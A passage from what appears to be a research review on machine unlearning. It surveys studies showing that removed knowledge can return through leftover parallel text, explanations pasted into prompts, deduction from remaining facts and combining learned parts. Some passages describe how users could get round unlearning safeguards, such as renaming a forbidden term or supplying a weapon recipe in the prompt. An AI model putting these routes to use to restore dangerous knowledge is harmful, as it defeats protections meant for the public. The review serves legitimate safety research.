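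*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) also found shared representations early in the training of EuroLLM, a model for European languages. Its developers had included parallel text from the start, so this doesn't show that a model can develop such representations without it. But in the last tenth of training, when the parallel text linked many languages to one another instead of mostly to English, the model more often produced the exact word the researchers expected, while its use of synonyms stayed about the same. That fits the idea that parallel text refines word choice more than it creates shared meanings.

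### A damaged skill and an intact foundation

These results make it plausible that a developer can badly damage a skill by deleting a small part of the training data, while leaving intact the shared representations of meaning behind it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a concept, because a model that can't translate a weapon recipe from English into German might still use what it learned from the English version to answer a question in German. But shared representations don't guarantee this transfer. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned facts in English could rarely state them in other languages.

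The difference between sentences and words may also help explain why unlearning in one language often doesn't affect the others. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the later layers, which turn meaning into words. If the links between words in different languages are weak, suppressing the German words for a fact may not suppress the Turkish ones, even when both draw on the same representation. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

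It is hard to tell how much of the remaining ability comes from shared meanings, because some bilingual text always escapes the filters. Shao and colleagues estimated the language of whole sentences, so an English sentence that explains one German word could easily get through. Their models' remaining 9.8 points could come from such sentences, from names and words that the languages share, or from the shared representations. The same doubt applies to the English-only models of Briakou and colleagues.

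The prompt also affects the scores. Shao and colleagues included five translated sentences in theirs, and these are parallel text, so even the low scores in their experiment came from models that had a little help. A user could supply far more, up to an entire grammar book. A test without examples can also make a model look worse than it is. Briakou and colleagues asked the full PaLM model to translate out of English without examples. The share of answers in the right language rose from 69% to 97% when the prompt used each language's own name for itself ("Français" instead of "French"). With five examples in the prompt, the choice of name no longer mattered.

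A model may have a skill even when it scores near zero. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on English documents joined to their French translations. Its score fell to 0.2 between 60 and 80 billion tokens. When they instead switched the same model to separate documents at 60 billion tokens, it reached 29.5 by 80 billion, compared with 17.8 for a model trained only on separate documents. The model had evidently learned a great deal from the joined documents that the score of 0.2 did not reflect.

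These experiments also didn't measure how much parallel text a model needs to relearn translation after a deletion. Zhou and colleagues lined up two models' representations with 4,000 sentence pairs, but lining up representations is easier than translating well. Qorib and colleagues got their best results by adding billions of tokens of parallel text at the end of training, but they didn't test how few would have been enough.

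All the deletion experiments used small models. Shao and colleagues trained models of at most 1.35 billion parameters and tested only major European languages in the Latin alphabet, where shared words and names make some translation possible without parallel text. Briakou and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and deletion did much less damage at that size. The effect of filtering out a whole subject may instead grow with model size. For translation, the limited evidence suggests that larger models make better use of whatever bilingual text the filter misses.

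## Restoring a concept by explaining it in the prompt

A few translated sentences in a prompt can replace some of the parallel text that a developer deleted from the training data. Users can try to restore any other concept in the same way, by explaining it in the prompt. If a good explanation is enough, this works no matter how thoroughly the developer removed the concept from the weights.

### The argument from in-context learning

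*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing a concept from a model can't stop people from using the model as if it still had the concept. Its harmless example is a model with six basic features for describing animals: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. The model combines these into three concepts. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops.

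Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, by training a new model on data that never mentions tigers. The new model still has the concepts "big" and "striped", because it uses them for zebras, and it still has "cat". A user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat. If the model can follow a definition, it can tell tigers from other animals as well as the original model could. If the developer had removed cats too, the user could first define a cat by its ears, eyes and tail. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the features themselves, and the model would lose the concept of a zebra as well.

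Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and write it as

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the altered one, and x is a question about the removed concept. The explanation can be short because the model already has the parts. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which of the six features an animal must have, so a model that treats them all as equally likely is missing only 6 bits.

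The argument assumes perfect removal, so a better unlearning method would not help. The usual definitions compare an altered model with one that never saw the data, so the best possible result by that standard is a model that never saw a tiger. A user can still explain tigers to that model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, but they expect filters to miss some requests because the harm in a request can depend on its context. They add that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

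### What the user has to bring

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, and its tiger example makes recovery look easier than it will often be, because the user supplies the whole definition and the model only applies it. Similarly, someone who types the leap-year rule into a prompt can check years more conveniently but learns nothing about the calendar. If a regulator worries that people will get a recipe from a model, someone who can already type out the recipe is less of a concern, although a model that can adapt or correct it might still help them.

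Shumailov and colleagues also have in mind a more troubling case, in which the user describes a substance by its properties and the model works out how to make it from the chemistry it has kept. The description is much shorter than the answer, and the model has to derive the rest. It can't do this for arbitrary information such as Dana's telephone number.

The argument also assumes that the model still knows the concepts used in the definition and can follow it. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description alone, and tacit knowledge is one likely reason.

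### Definitions that no model had seen

Artificial concepts offer a cleaner test because they are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) used items with seven or eight features, each low, medium or high. A concept specifies which features matter, which levels count, and how to combine the conditions. One concept might cover every item whose first feature is low or medium and whose fifth is medium or high. Others require only one of their conditions to hold, or some minimum number of them.

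Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters classified 76% to 100% of new items correctly when the prompt gave the full definition in plain English, and 67% to 83% when it gave 100 or 200 classified examples instead. Guessing would give 50%. The definition worked better than the examples for every model and every type of concept. These results support the argument from in-context learning for short rules like these.

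Liu and colleagues also examined which parts of a definition a model needs. They gave the models the examples and part of the definition, and asked them to write out the whole rule. In nearly every case the examples ruled out all other rules of the permitted kind, so a perfect reasoner would not have needed any of the definition. But the models almost never found the rule from the examples alone, and tended to list nearly every feature as relevant.

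When the prompt named only the relevant features, the models recovered between 19% and 84% of the rules in which every condition had to hold, depending on the model, and none of the other two types. When the prompt also gave the levels, they recovered at least 97% of the rules in which every condition had to hold and at least 81% of those in which one was enough. For the remaining type, two of the four models also needed to be told the minimum number of conditions. By that point the prompt contained the complete definition, so the high scores mostly show that the models could copy it out. The failures are more informative, because they show that a user who remembers half of a definition can't rely on models like these to work out the other half from examples.

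A small mistake in the definitions also made the models much worse at recovering rules. Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to the definition of each relevant feature and kept the examples, which contradicted the mistake, in the prompt. For concepts that required only one condition, the share of rules recovered fell from 81–100% to 0–38%. The models seem mostly to have followed the faulty definition instead of checking it against the examples.

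This should give a developer little reassurance. After Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to infer rules from examples, the share it recovered without any part of the definition rose from zero to 97%. They trained it only on concepts with a minimum number of conditions, but it did about as well on the other two types.

### A language from one book

Unlike the leap-year rule, a language can't be explained in a sentence. Kalamang, a Papuan language, is almost absent from models' training data. According to *SIEVE* (2026), the internet has very little of it beyond a single grammar book. Nobody removed Kalamang from these models, but a model trained on so little of a language is in much the same position as one from which the language was removed.

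In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, including Eline Visser, the linguist who wrote the Kalamang grammar, published the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book. A model has to translate between Kalamang and English using material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, lists this material as the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Google soon tested Gemini 1.5, whose prompt could hold the entire 500-page grammar, and reported that the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

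That result seemed to show that a model could learn a language from an explanation. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) questioned the evidence. The tests had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The person who provided the human comparison wasn't fluent in Kalamang, yet rated both the model's translations and their own. Most importantly, the book contains more than a thousand translated examples as well as explanations of the grammar, and nobody had tested which of the two the models were using.

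### Scoring parts of words

Aycock and colleagues scored the translations with a variant of chrF, a measure that Maja Popović introduced in 2015. BLEU gives no credit for a word that is almost right, which is a drawback for languages that build long words out of many parts. ChrF compares runs of one to six characters instead. Precision, P, is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the human translation, and recall, R, is the share of the human translation's runs that the model produced. After averaging each over the six lengths, the score is

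chrF = 100 · (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where β is normally 2, which makes recall count for more than precision.

Suppose the human translation is "eating" and the model writes "eats". For simplicity, this example counts only single characters and pairs of characters. Three of the model's four characters and two of its three pairs match, so P is the average of 3/4 and 2/3, or about 0.71. The human translation has six characters and five pairs, so R is the average of 3/6 and 2/5, or 0.45. The score is 49, although no whole word matches. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* explains that the variant chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

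Even a useless translation usually scores above zero because texts in the same alphabet share some letters. The scores below should therefore be compared with the score of a model given no explanation in its prompt.

### Examples or explanations

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples, including word pairs, from the rest of the book. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, and tested its translations of 100 sentences in each direction. The table gives chrF++ scores.

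| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Word list alone | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Examples chosen for each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points lower. The explanations did much worse in both directions, and a plain word list worked better.

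The explanations still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, from 11.0 to 22.6, but the gain may have come from the many Kalamang words in them rather than from any grammar the model learned. Across prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the length of the prompt made no significant difference. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations added no significant advantage beyond the words they contain. However, the correlation covers a small number of prompts, and prompts with more vocabulary often had more examples too.

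One of their results complicates the conclusion. With only the book's sentence pairs in the prompt, the score for translation into Kalamang was 26.6. Adding glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, raised it to 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book. Glosses are a form of grammatical analysis, so grammar may help when somebody has already applied it to a particular sentence. The glosses made no real difference to translation into English.

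The explanations could also make translation worse. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, a better-documented language, and scored 26.6 when translating into it without help. It scored 25.8 with the examples from a Guarani grammar and 19.3 with the explanations.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, reached a similar conclusion with Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. Dictionary entries raised GPT-4o's BLEU score from 3.4 to 7.6, and adding ten example sentences similar to the one being translated raised it to 8.8. Ten random examples or excerpts from grammars hardly helped. To check that the models weren't relying on Manchu they had seen in training, the researchers also encrypted the language by replacing its characters. They found that most of the models' translation performance came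 from the material in the prompt.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose models did better with a definition than with examples. The most likely reason is that the concepts differ in how much arbitrary information they contain. A definition can fully state a rule about two or three features in a few bits. A language contains thousands of arbitrary pairings of words with meanings, none of which can be inferred from rules about word order, so a user who wants to restore that kind of knowledge has to supply the pairings.

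Any one task requires little of that material in the prompt. For translation into Kalamang, the 800 tokens of selected examples worked better than a prompt over a hundred times as long. But the researchers chose five examples for each word of each test sentence, and they needed the whole collection to do that. So a user may need a large library even when the prompt is short.

### Training models to use the prompt

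Most of these models date from 2024. In 2026 researchers asked whether training could make a model better at using such material in any language.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on eleven languages and language varieties, then tested them on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang. Each prompt contained two dictionary entries for every word, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several translations of the same sentence, a program scores each one with chrF, and training makes the better ones more probable. If rᵢ is the score of one translation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for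 the group, the translation's weight in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

so a translation with an above-average score gets a positive weight and one with a below-average score gets a negative weight.

Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's average chrF, which is scored from 0 to 1, from 0.18 to 0.27 on the five new languages. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average to 0.09, though it did better than reinforcement learning on the languages in the training data. Fine-tuning did slightly improve translation into Kalamang, but on three of the other new languages, the fine-tuned model scored higher without the helpful material in the prompt. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model the training languages but weakened its ability to use new information.

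The prompts contained much more than grammar, so the gain doesn't show that the model had learned to apply explanations. Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training and testing, leaving out each kind of material in turn. For translation into Kalamang, grammar again mattered least. The score was 0.35 with everything, 0.33 without the grammar, 0.27 without the example sentences, 0.26 without the dictionary and 0.17 with none of them.

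Still, this is a problem for anyone who relies on a concept being hard to restore. The training contained no Kalamang, yet it made Kalamang easier to restore from a prompt. A developer who removes a concept and later improves the model's general use of its prompts may make that concept easier to restore without training on it. The effect was modest, and a chrF of 0.27 is far from good translation, but these were very small models by the standards of 2026.

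Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, found a way to make grammatical rules more useful. They worked with Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. One prompt listed dictionary entries and the rules relevant to a sentence. Another led the model through the sentence step by step, combining words into larger and larger phrases. It introduced each rule where it applied and left blanks for the model to fill in with translations.

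For Chintang, the step-by-step prompt raised the best model's score from 43 to 65 out of 100, as judged by another model that compared the meaning with a reference translation. For Xibe, the score rose only from 60 to 63. The step-by-step prompt also identified each word's grammatical role and the words it belonged with, information that came from experts who had analysed the sentence by hand. The researchers understate this difference when they describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information.

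Training the models to produce such an analysis themselves brought small and inconsistent gains. They soon learned the format but often got the sentence's structure wrong. With an eight-billion-parameter model, for example, the step-by-step prompt raised the Chintang score from 24 to 46, while training on completed analyses raised it only to 26. These models were much better at following a worked analysis than at producing one from general rules. A user who explains a removed skill through its principles may therefore have to do much of the analysis for the model.

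### When unlearning also blocks the explanation

Some unlearning methods damage the model in a way that also stops it from using an explanation in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues had instead expected imperfect unlearning to be even easier to undo than perfect removal, since it leaves more of the concept behind.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, used six methods to make models forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. On a model with 2 billion parameters, answer quality was 15.5% to 100% lower than the original model's. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU reduced it to almost nothing. After RMU, the model just repeated a meaningless syllable when asked one question with the answer printed above it. In one case they also reworded the information, then presented it as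 a simple puzzle, and the model failed both times.

A model that had never seen the authors could easily read about them in a prompt, so by the retraining standard, failing to do so is damage rather than better forgetting. A regulator might still welcome a model that can't use a dangerous recipe even when somebody pastes it in, but this failure would be an unreliable safeguard. The printed tests changed the wording around a fact but kept the author's name, and a user trying to get round the block could use a different name, as Shumailov and colleagues suggest for a forbidden term.

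Peng and colleagues consider the failure a defect for another reason. They are concerned with material that is harmless but protected, such as a copyrighted chapter or someone's personal records. A company may have to remove it from the weights, but a customer who pastes in their own records still expects the model to read them. Their remedy, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, adds a third term, λ · C, to the usual terms for the forget set and the retain set. The number λ sets its weight, and C measures how far the new model's answers differ from the original's when the prompt contains the forgotten information. For each question q with supporting text c, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

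KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_old(· | q, c))

which is zero when the two models give every possible continuation the same probability. C is the average over the forget set. Training then keeps the original behaviour when the answer is in the prompt, while still making the forgotten answers less likely when the question stands alone.

The table shows the smaller model's results, which another model scored from 0 to 1. NPO is negative preference optimization, and UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted word probabilities instead of penalising the old answers.

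| Method | Question alone: before | Question alone: with the new term | Answer in the prompt: before | Answer in the prompt: with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

With RMU, the model went from being unable to use the information in the prompt to using it almost perfectly, and it still couldn't answer without that information. A model with 8 billion parameters gave similar results. With NPO, though, the extra term made the model recall slightly more of what it was meant to forget. The tests used invented authors and short passages, which are much easier to use than a grammar book.

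For a company that must delete someone's records, this is close to the ideal result. It is also an example of what Shumailov and colleagues warn about, because the model can no longer recall the information but uses it as soon as a user supplies it. A developer could include the extra term for personal records and leave it out for a weapon recipe, but would then be relying on the side effects of unlearning to stop the model from using a recipe supplied in the prompt. Researchers have run a similar open-book test on models whose developers filtered dangerous subjects out of the training data.

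## Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

A user has to know a concept already to explain it in a prompt. Deduction requires less knowledge from the user, because the model may still store other facts that together imply the missing one.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter goal than removing a fact, which they call deep unlearning. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions from them. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that repeated use of the rules adds to it. If the model loses a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned a target fact k when

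k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In other words, the rules no longer lead from the remaining facts to k. This is much like contracting a belief base, with the rules held fixed. For example, suppose a model knows six facts about a family:

1. Sam is Tom's father.
2. Ruth is Tom's mother.
3. Sam is Ruth's husband.
4. Una is Tom's sister.
5. Sam is Una's father.
6. Ruth is Una's mother.

Nobody in this family remarries, so three rules hold: a mother's husband is the father of her children, siblings have the same father, and children of the same mother are siblings.

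A developer who wants to remove fact 1 can't just delete it, because it follows from facts 2 and 3. If the developer also deletes fact 3, the marriage, fact 1 still follows because Sam is Una's father and Una is Tom's sister. Deleting fact 4 as well doesn't help, because Ruth is the mother of both children, which makes Una Tom's sister. The developer then has to delete fact 6 too, or restore fact 4 and delete fact 5 instead.

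A deletion set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts makes the target deducible again. This family has four such sets: {1, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 5, 6}. The first contains every fact about Sam, and the second contains every fact about Tom. Deleting either of the other two splits the family into two pairs with no known connection between them. Hiding one fact therefore requires deleting at least two others, so the model loses at least half of what it knew about the family.

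Wu, Yadav and colleagues use a program to search for minimal sets of facts to delete so that the target can't be deduced. The program starts from the target and looks for premises that would imply it. If all the premises of an inference are still present, it deletes one of them, then checks whether other facts imply the deleted one. At the end, it puts back any fact it didn't need to delete. In their invented families, the program found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts, and removing a single fact could require deleting more than ten.

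They score an unlearning method by comparing U, the facts the model actually lost, with whichever minimal set U* it came closest to completing:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Recall is the share of the necessary deletions that the method made, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. Suppose a method makes the model lose facts 1, 3 and 4. The closest minimal set is {1, 3, 4, 6}, so recall is 75%, and accuracy is 100% because the model kept facts 2 and 5. Yet fact 1 still follows from facts 2, 5 and 6. High recall is therefore limited evidence that a fact can no longer be deduced, because one remaining way to deduce it is enough. A later version of the paper adds another measure, Success-DU.

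Wu, Yadav and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on facts about invented families, along with each person's birth year, birthplace and job, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 77% once recall had reached 80%. Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little loss of accuracy.

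Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 80% for the biographical facts but fell to about 60% for family relationships. Some loss is unavoidable in a connected set of facts, but the accuracy measure leaves out the facts in U*, so the methods also removed facts they could have kept. A regulator who wanted a weapon recipe deeply unlearned would face the same problem with the ordinary chemistry from which it can be deduced.

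These scores depend on which facts a model can still state. They don't show whether the model would combine the remaining facts itself, although a user could do so by hand.

### Questions that take several steps

Other researchers ask an altered model questions whose answers depend on a removed fact. If the identity of Tesla's chief executive has been removed, for example, the model should also fail to answer where Tesla's chief executive was born. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested about a thousand such questions, most of which involved one removed fact. An answer counted as recoverable if the model ranked it first among its predictions.

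Negative preference optimization, combined with training on a retain set, lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on direct questions from 99.2% to 66.8%, but lowered its score on multi-step questions only from 98.1% to 90.0%. Since the model could still give two-thirds of the removed facts when asked directly, that result is weak evidence of deduction. The score of a smaller model, Phi-3.5, fell further on direct questions, from 89.1% to 36.6%, but rose on multi-step questions from 81.4% to 88.5%, probably because training on the retain set made the model better at such questions in general.

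The ranking may also overstate what the models could do. The original Llama model's written answers to the multi-step questions scored only 29 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers.

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, which splits a question into smaller ones and has the original model answer each. If the altered model is very uncertain about any of these answers, the system refuses to reply. MUNCH restricts the use of the knowledge but doesn't remove it, and the developer has to keep a model that still has it.

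Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate their questions from the model's own answers before unlearning. They prompt it about a person such as Stephen King, then about the things mentioned in its answers, and connect the answers in a graph. A one-step question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and a two-step question is "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered questions about people it was supposed to forget.

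| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| After unlearning, average of 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| After unlearning, best method | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |

Longer questions were harder for the original model but easier for the altered ones. Asking the altered models to work step by step made no real difference. The methods also removed too much. Accuracy on facts one step away from the target, which the model should have kept, fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%.

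Shah and colleagues suggest that the model uses different layers to answer one-step and two-step questions. They translated the original model's internal activity into words and found that the model usually identified the answer to a one-step question in the middle layers. For a two-step question, it identified the book in the early layers and the author in later ones. Unlearning on direct questions might therefore damage the one-step route and leave the two-step route intact. They offer this as a possible explanation and didn't test it by disrupting the two-step route.

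The model may also answer the longer question in one step. A page that mentions Jack Torrance is likely to mention Stephen King, so the model could have learned to connect the two names directly. In that case, the longer question is closer to a rewording with a different clue than to a deduction. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests of unlearning rely on spurious correlations, and that some give the model so much new information that they reteach it the removed material.

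The pattern that Shah and colleagues found doesn't hold in general. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms of reasoning, including chains of facts, elimination, and transferring a property between two names for the same thing. They applied six unlearning methods to three models and measured the percentage by which accuracy fell. Chains revealed more than direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and less in the other 8.

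Results on elimination questions varied even more. Negative preference optimization on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions but by only 16% on elimination questions. RMU on Llama reduced it by 22% on direct questions and by 81% on elimination questions. Some correct answers to elimination questions may be guesses, because elimination narrows the options. A developer who tests only direct questions and chains could miss the type of question that reveals the most remaining knowledge.

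### Which neighbouring facts to keep

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests removal on facts from Wikidata and includes inverse questions, which start from the answer and ask for the subject. Negative preference optimization cut the overlap between a Llama model's answers and the correct ones from 93% to 37% on direct questions, from 89% to 59% on multi-step questions, and only from 90% to 79% on inverse questions. A user who got no answer to "Who is Tom's father?" might still learn that it is Sam by asking for the names of Sam's children.

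The paper's own method, NEDS, trains the model to assign less probability to the target while keeping its answers to up to ten closely related questions. It reduced the overlap to zero for direct and multi-step questions and to 28% for inverse ones. The score for facts the model should have kept fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70.

These results look much better than those of Wu, Yadav and colleagues, but the two tests cover different facts. Dahal and colleagues score retention on facts that are more than three links from the target and can't be used to deduce it. The unavoidable damage from deep unlearning is to nearby facts that can be used to deduce the target, which this score excludes. NEDS also deliberately preserves related facts, so a user might be able to deduce the target from them even though the model doesn't.

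*Do LLMs Really Forget?* addresses that possibility by recording the related facts that remain in an altered model, along with the model's confidence in each. A more capable language model then judges whether the target follows from them. This seems a better test for a regulator, who has no reason to assume that the altered model will do all the reasoning itself.

### Facts scattered through the training data

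A correct answer in most of these tests shows that the removed fact survived in some form, but not that the model deduced it from other facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to deduction in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a model on separate examples, each stating the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number.

The distance from a known city places a hidden city somewhere on a circle. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance determines which is right. A model trained on such distances could say that the hidden city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered through its training data. In other tests, models trained only on pairs of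 inputs and outputs could state the function that connected them.

Treutlein and colleagues warn that when developers censor dangerous facts, the remaining documents may still imply them. But their model already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to connect it with a code number. If it had been choosing among a thousand large cities, it would have needed about 10 bits of information to identify Paris. They also found this kind of reasoning unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

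Models can fail completely at a much simpler deduction. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When the models had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step first, or if both facts had appeared in the same document.

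A 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, narrows the result. Models still failed to combine two invented facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining. The premises of a removed fact will often have been learned in pretraining too, so developers can rely less than it first seemed on the original failure to keep a model from deducing that fact.

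Training may explain why models could identify Paris but not the spouse's birthplace. Treating the code number as Paris helps a model predict every distance in the training set, so training reinforces that connection. Finding the birthplace requires combining two separate facts, and a model can predict each one perfectly without combining them. Models could combine facts from a single document, so the results also fit the possibility that Shah and colleagues' questions relied on names that appear together in text.

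These experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may succeed where the tested ones failed. The failures also matter little when a user can let the model reason in writing, which the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent.

### Proving a deleted theorem again

Deduction can recover the most in mathematics, where a few axioms imply many theorems. Yang proposes using unlearning to test whether a model can discover a result or only remember it. The test would delete a theorem along with its forget-closure, including the lemmas (intermediate results) that lead to it. The model would then have to prove the theorem again from the permitted axioms, and a proof assistant such as Lean would check each step of the formal proof.

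Yang suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty in number theory or combinatorics. A second pilot would delete the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which searches a text for a string of characters. When a partial match fails, the algorithm uses repetitions in the string to avoid checking the same characters again. The altered model would have to invent an efficient method from first principles, and hidden tests would check its answers and speed.

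Success is hard to interpret because the model may be recalling the old proof from a trace left in its weights, and no unlearning method tested so far reliably blocks every route to even a single fact. Failure is also ambiguous, because deleting so many lemmas may damage the model's general mathematical ability.

Yang plans to use reworded and multi-step questions to check whether any knowledge of the theorem remains, but this check could reject the models the test is meant to find. A model that can derive the theorem from the permitted axioms can also answer questions that depend on it, and its answers look the same as those of a model that still remembers the theorem. The check would therefore have to distinguish reasoning from memory, which is what the test was meant to do.

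Open problems avoid this difficulty because there is no existing proof to delete. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

These results answer much of Yang's original question. They show that AI systems can construct proofs that nobody gave them, since a model can't have memorized a proof that no training text contained. They also suggest that a strong model may still be able to prove a theorem after its developer removes every copy of the proof from the training data. Many known theorems are probably easier to prove than the new ones, and a user who asks for a proof supplies the theorem's statement.

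But the systems that solved open problems had the surrounding mathematics to work with, including partial results and techniques from related proofs. Yang's test would delete much of that material, and their success doesn't show how a model would do without it. Nor does it show that every model can recover every theorem, because we can infer little from these successes about failed attempts or smaller models.

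The comparison is even weaker outside mathematics. A chemical procedure may depend on measurements that the model has lost, and a proof assistant can't check whether a proposed reaction will work.

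## Assembling a missing concept from its parts

Deduction can restore a fact that other facts imply, but a developer may also want to remove abilities, such as drawing a certain kind of picture or carrying out a certain kind of command. A model that has never seen an example of the task may still manage it by combining parts it learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalization. If models do this reliably, a developer can remove a combination only by removing one of its parts, which, like removing stripes to get rid of tigers, also affects other concepts that use that part.

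### Learning to jump twice

Someone who knows what "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice" on first hearing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested recurrent networks, then the leading technology for machine translation. Its data set, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, with sequences of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times.

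The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the full range of commands for walking, running and looking, but showed them "jump" only on its own. The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

The networks scored 90.3% on the same test with "turn left". The training data included that command only on its own too, but it included the action many times, because commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn. Removing the combinations that name a part may therefore have little effect if other training examples still use that part.

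After training on a few combinations of "jump" with other words, the network could handle most of the others. It got 38.3% of the remaining commands right after training on 8 different combinations, 77.8% after 16, and 88.4% after 32. Lake and Baroni repeated these examples until "jump" commands made up a tenth of the 100,000 training steps, so the recovery required few distinct examples but many training steps.

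These results are now dated, and researchers soon qualified them. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that well-tuned networks with attention, a mechanism for focusing on relevant words, could generalise to some degree on SCAN. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

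The largest improvement came from changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network received examples of made-up words and the symbols they stood for, then had to interpret new combinations of those words. On a grammar it had not seen, the best trained network got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. People who took the same test got 80.7% right.

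For SCAN, a simpler method that kept swapping the meanings of words during training cut the error rate on new "jump" commands from 99.27% to 0.22%. The swaps probably also showed the network the jumping action inside longer sequences, under other names, the kind of evidence that had helped with "turn left". The network still failed on every action sequence longer than any in training.

A network that can't combine a concept's parts may need only a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning on other languages made Kalamang easier to restore from a prompt, and practice at combining words might similarly make a removed combination easier to restore.

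### Small blue triangles

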